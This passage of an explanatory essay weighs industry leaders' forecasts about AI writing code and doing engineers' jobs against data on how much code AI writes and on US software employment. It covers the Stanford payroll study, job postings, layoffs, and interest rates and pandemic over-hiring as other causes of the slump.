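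Truell's hope is also in tension with his forecast that the world will want more engineers. The largest technology companies employ tens of thousands of them. If their successors can do equally important work with 2,000 people in total, engineering jobs will grow only if there are far more such companies or if employers outside the technology industry hire many more engineers. Those employers include banks, hospitals and the biotechnology company where Truell once worked.

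## Other AI leaders' predictions and the record on code and jobs

Cursor's hiring doesn't show how many engineers the world will employ, and the leaders of other AI companies disagree about that number. Some of them disagree less than they seem to, because people often treat three claims as one: that AI will write most code, that AI will do most of an engineer's job, and that employers will need fewer engineers. An engineer who no longer types any code may still spend the day on design and testing, and employers may find new tasks for engineers who hand most of their old ones to AI.

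In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had mistaken his forecast about code for a forecast that 90 percent of engineers would become unnecessary (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He called the two "worlds apart." He expects models to write 90 percent of the lines of code first, then all of them. Later they would do 90 percent of engineers' tasks, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could move to higher-level work, but he expects demand for them to fall by 90 percent eventually.

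### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's, with the 90 percent due by 10 September 2025.

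That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent, and the company-wide share might have been close to that if throwaway scripts were included.

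Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In February, Amodei repeated to Patel that his forecast had come true at Anthropic. But in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent as of May 2026, and it would presumably have said 90 percent if the share had been that high. Both men were probably generalising from the most enthusiastic teams or counting code that nobody merged.

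Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). If this count is comparable with the one from May, Anthropic probably passed 90 percent 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had predicted three to six months, so he would be eight to twelve months late, even for his own company.

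Anthropic is also about as favourable a case as one could find, because its engineers build the model, use it heavily and work on fairly new programs. Cherny told Casey Newton in May 2026 that coding was "solved" only for the kind he does, and that Claude still makes mistakes in the huge, complicated programs of customers such as NASA (Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*). A Cursor employee put the figure for average large companies in 2026 at over 60 percent, so the industry as a whole may well still be below 90 percent.

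Truell never disputed that AI would write most code. In August 2025, his most optimistic case was that AI would be able to do over half of programming in about a year. He and Amodei therefore differed only on timing on this claim, and Truell's slower forecast was closer to what happened.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also put the average engineer's daily code in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. It had put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter at eight times. A few people running large teams of agents could pull the average far above the typical figure, or the company may have changed what it counts. The prospectus does not specify whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

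Neither multiple measures how much an engineer's output of useful software has grown. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with AI writing 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it so easy to generate code of little value. Patel raised a similar doubt with Amodei, saying that people were starting a lot of projects but that he saw no renaissance of software with features that would not otherwise exist.

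This is a bigger problem for Truell than for Amodei, since Truell's case for more jobs depends on that extra software. Amodei replied that adoption is very fast but not instant, because large companies have to go through legal checks, change security permissions and rewrite older tools. That was a reasonable answer in February 2026, but it will be less convincing if agents keep improving for several years and customers still don't notice much new software.

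### How much of the job AI does

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The end of that range, January 2027, is only weeks before Truell's deadline for cloud agents to do the vast majority of development work. Truell expects engineers to still break down problems and review results, while Amodei expects AI to take over those jobs too. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that human programmers would be more productive as long as AI was bad at some parts of the work, such as overall design and judging whether a design is secure, but that AI would eventually pick off "all those little islands".

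So far AI has taken over much less of the engineer's job than of the coding. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading a project is harder than contributing to one, and AI research is not typical software engineering, so the figure doesn't apply to engineers elsewhere. But even at Anthropic, where Claude writes nearly all the code, people lead most of the AI research and development.

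Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The person's role is close to the job Truell described when he said engineers would become logic designers.

The same study gives less reason to expect that software engineers will hold that job. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. People who knew more about the subject of the task succeeded more often, and Claude did more work for each instruction they gave. A biologist may therefore direct an agent to build a biology tool about as well as an engineer could. The comparison probably overstates how well non-engineers do, though, because people choose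 their own tasks, and a lawyer's small script counts as much as an engineer's payment system.

Cherny expects software engineering to stop being a distinct occupation. In February 2026 he predicted that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it (Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). The words "start to" make this forecast hard to disprove. He also said that engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that in a year or two this would not matter. Truell, by contrast, thinks professionals will have to see and control how their software works even in the long run.

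Elon Musk went further, telling the staff of his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 that perhaps by the end of the year people would not bother with code at all, because AI would directly produce the binary, the raw instructions that a processor runs. Coding agents still mostly write ordinary code. Truell wants people to be able to read and change a program's logic, and he built his company, which Musk now owns, around that idea. He would have reason to object if AI wrote binaries directly, because almost nobody can read them.

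### How many engineers employers will need

Amodei compares the change in software to the mechanisation of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, although farms produce far more food. People can eat only so much, so cheaper food did not create enough extra demand to keep farmers employed. In Truell's argument, software is more like coal in Jevons's Britain, where more efficient use increased total demand.

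Amodei and Truell may disagree less about demand than their predictions suggest. If AI made engineers ten times as productive and engineers still had a hand in all software, employment would fall by 90 percent only if cheaper software brought in no extra sales, which is hard to believe. Amodei's forecast is more plausible if AI builds most software without engineers, which he expects and Truell doubts. They therefore mainly disagree about whether professionals must stay in control.

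Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has a view between these two. He told Ben Thompson of Stratechery in March 2025 that each engineer would do much more for a while, and that at some point fewer engineers might be needed. Truell could accept the first prediction, but Altman gave no date for the second, so it is unclear how long they would agree. Musk made a broader forecast in November 2025, telling an investment forum that work of any kind would be optional in ten to twenty years, which would make the demand for engineers matter much less to people who might have become one.

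Some industry leaders agree with Truell. Thomas Dohmke, then the head of GitHub, which sells a rival coding assistant, said in mid-2025 that the smartest companies would hire more developers. He reasoned that if AI makes one developer ten times as productive, ten developers can do a hundred times as much. This calculation covers how much such a company could build but not whether anyone would buy it, and Truell's argument has the same gap.

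Cherny's prediction could come true even if the number of professional engineers fell, though it sounds even more favourable to Truell. Cherny told Newton that in three years 100 times as many people would be writing code or using agents to write it. The world has at least 20 million professional programmers, so that would mean at least two billion people, over half of everyone with a job. Most of them would have to be people such as accountants, nurses and managers who make some software as part of their work. Truell expects only about 5 percent of the world to care enough to build software. As for engineers, Cherny expects some companies to need fewer and others many more, and said his own team was constantly short of good ones.

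Most of the technology executives Newton interviewed expected more demand for engineers, but Eugenia Kuyda did not. She founded Replika, an AI companion app, and Wabi, which lets people make phone apps by describing them. In June 2026 she called the fear of job loss "super justified" and said she no longer hired junior engineers (Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*). In her view, an outstanding engineer with agents is now so productive that too much work is lost when that person spends time on a beginner. She thinks a start-up can be worth a billion dollars with 10 to 15 people, whereas Replika had more than 100.

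Kuyda's plan for 10 to 15 people doesn't count Wabi's contractors, some of whom work full-time. Smaller companies also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. If the typical start-up shrank from 100 people to 15, nearly seven times as many start-ups would keep total employment steady, and Kuyda agrees with Truell that AI makes new software much easier to build. They disagree about who will build it. She expects ordinary people to replace many of the apps they now pay for with ones they make or adapt themselves, and Wabi's success depends on their doing so.

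### What has happened to engineers' jobs

The best-known study of AI's effect on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. The study used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed occupations for different age groups. Their main estimate controls for anything that affects a whole company at once, such as a fall in its sales.

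Workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI saw a 13 percent relative decline in employment after late 2022. The November 2025 update raised this figure to 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than cutting their pay.

In March 2025, The Washington Post analysed figures from official surveys, which count workers of all ages. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities used data on job advertisements from the job site Indeed.

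| Measure for the United States | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers aged 22 to 25, ADP records | Late 2022 to July 2025 | Down nearly 20 percent |
| Computer programmers, official survey | 2023 to early 2025 | Down 27.5 percent |
| Software developers, official survey | 2023 to early 2025 | Down 0.3 percent |
| Technology job postings, Indeed | February 2020 to July 2025 | Down 36 percent |
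| Software engineer postings, Indeed | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Up 11 percent |

The split between programmers and developers fits Truell's account of the job fairly well. In the official definitions, programmers mainly write code to someone else's design, while developers also work out what the software should do. There are far more developers than programmers, so the collapse in programmer jobs had only a limited effect on the total. Some of the decline may also come from employers retitling programmers as developers.

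Total developer employment could also hold steady despite the fall among young developers. If a tenth of developers are between 22 and 25, losing a fifth of them lowers overall employment by 2 percent, which modest hiring of older developers could offset. New graduates would have a harder time finding work, though, and employers would still need a way to get experienced engineers later if they don't train beginners now.

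Postings are a more erratic measure, because a company can advertise a job it never fills or hire ten people from one advertisement. The 11 percent rise also started from a very low level, but it is hard to reconcile with a rapid collapse in demand during a year when coding agents improved enormously.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI have been few compared with ordinary job losses. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month across all occupations, while American employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Some employers may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, and others may prefer not to mention it. A count of layoffs also leaves out people who were never hired, such as the junior Kuyda did not take on,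 and the ADP records suggest that they may be the larger group.

Sahil Lavingia, chief executive of Gumroad, an online marketplace for creators, told The Information in mid-2025 that the company had steadily reduced its number of human developers over two years while making heavy use of Cursor and another coding agent, Devin. Truell's critics would predict this result, but Gumroad is only one company, and Lavingia was already known for running it with as few people as possible. In 2021 he described it as having no full-time employees. Cheaper software did not lead him to hire more engineers, but he may be less inclined to do so than most employers.

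### Interest rates, over-hiring and AI

Most of the slump in software job postings happened before AI could have caused it. Software postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their February 2020 level, and by the end of 2023 they had fallen below the February 2020 level. Cursor didn't launch until March 2023, and AI coding tools that year mostly suggested a few lines at a time.

Other causes fit those dates much better. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 percent by mid-2023, which made it expensive to fund start-ups and projects that would not earn money for years. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta, for example, roughly doubled its staff between the end of 2019 and autumn 2022, then announced 21,000 job cuts within about four months. From 2022, American tax law also made software more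 expensive to develop by requiring companies to spread the deduction for engineers' salaries over at least five years. In July 2025, Congress reversed this for work done in the United States.

These causes don't explain the Stanford results as easily. Higher interest rates affect a whole company, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company. But their method cannot fully rule out a freeze on hiring engineers in particular. Such a freeze would shrink the youngest group even without layoffs, because people move out of it when they turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older engineers would keep their jobs, so the result would look a lot like AI replacing juniors.

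The strongest reason to think AI played some part is that employment also fell among young customer service workers, who did not have the same pandemic hiring boom or the same tax change. AI likely caused some of the loss of openings for young engineers by 2025, but probably not the earlier crash in postings. The Stanford records end in September 2025, before Cursor's customers began handing whole features to cloud agents.
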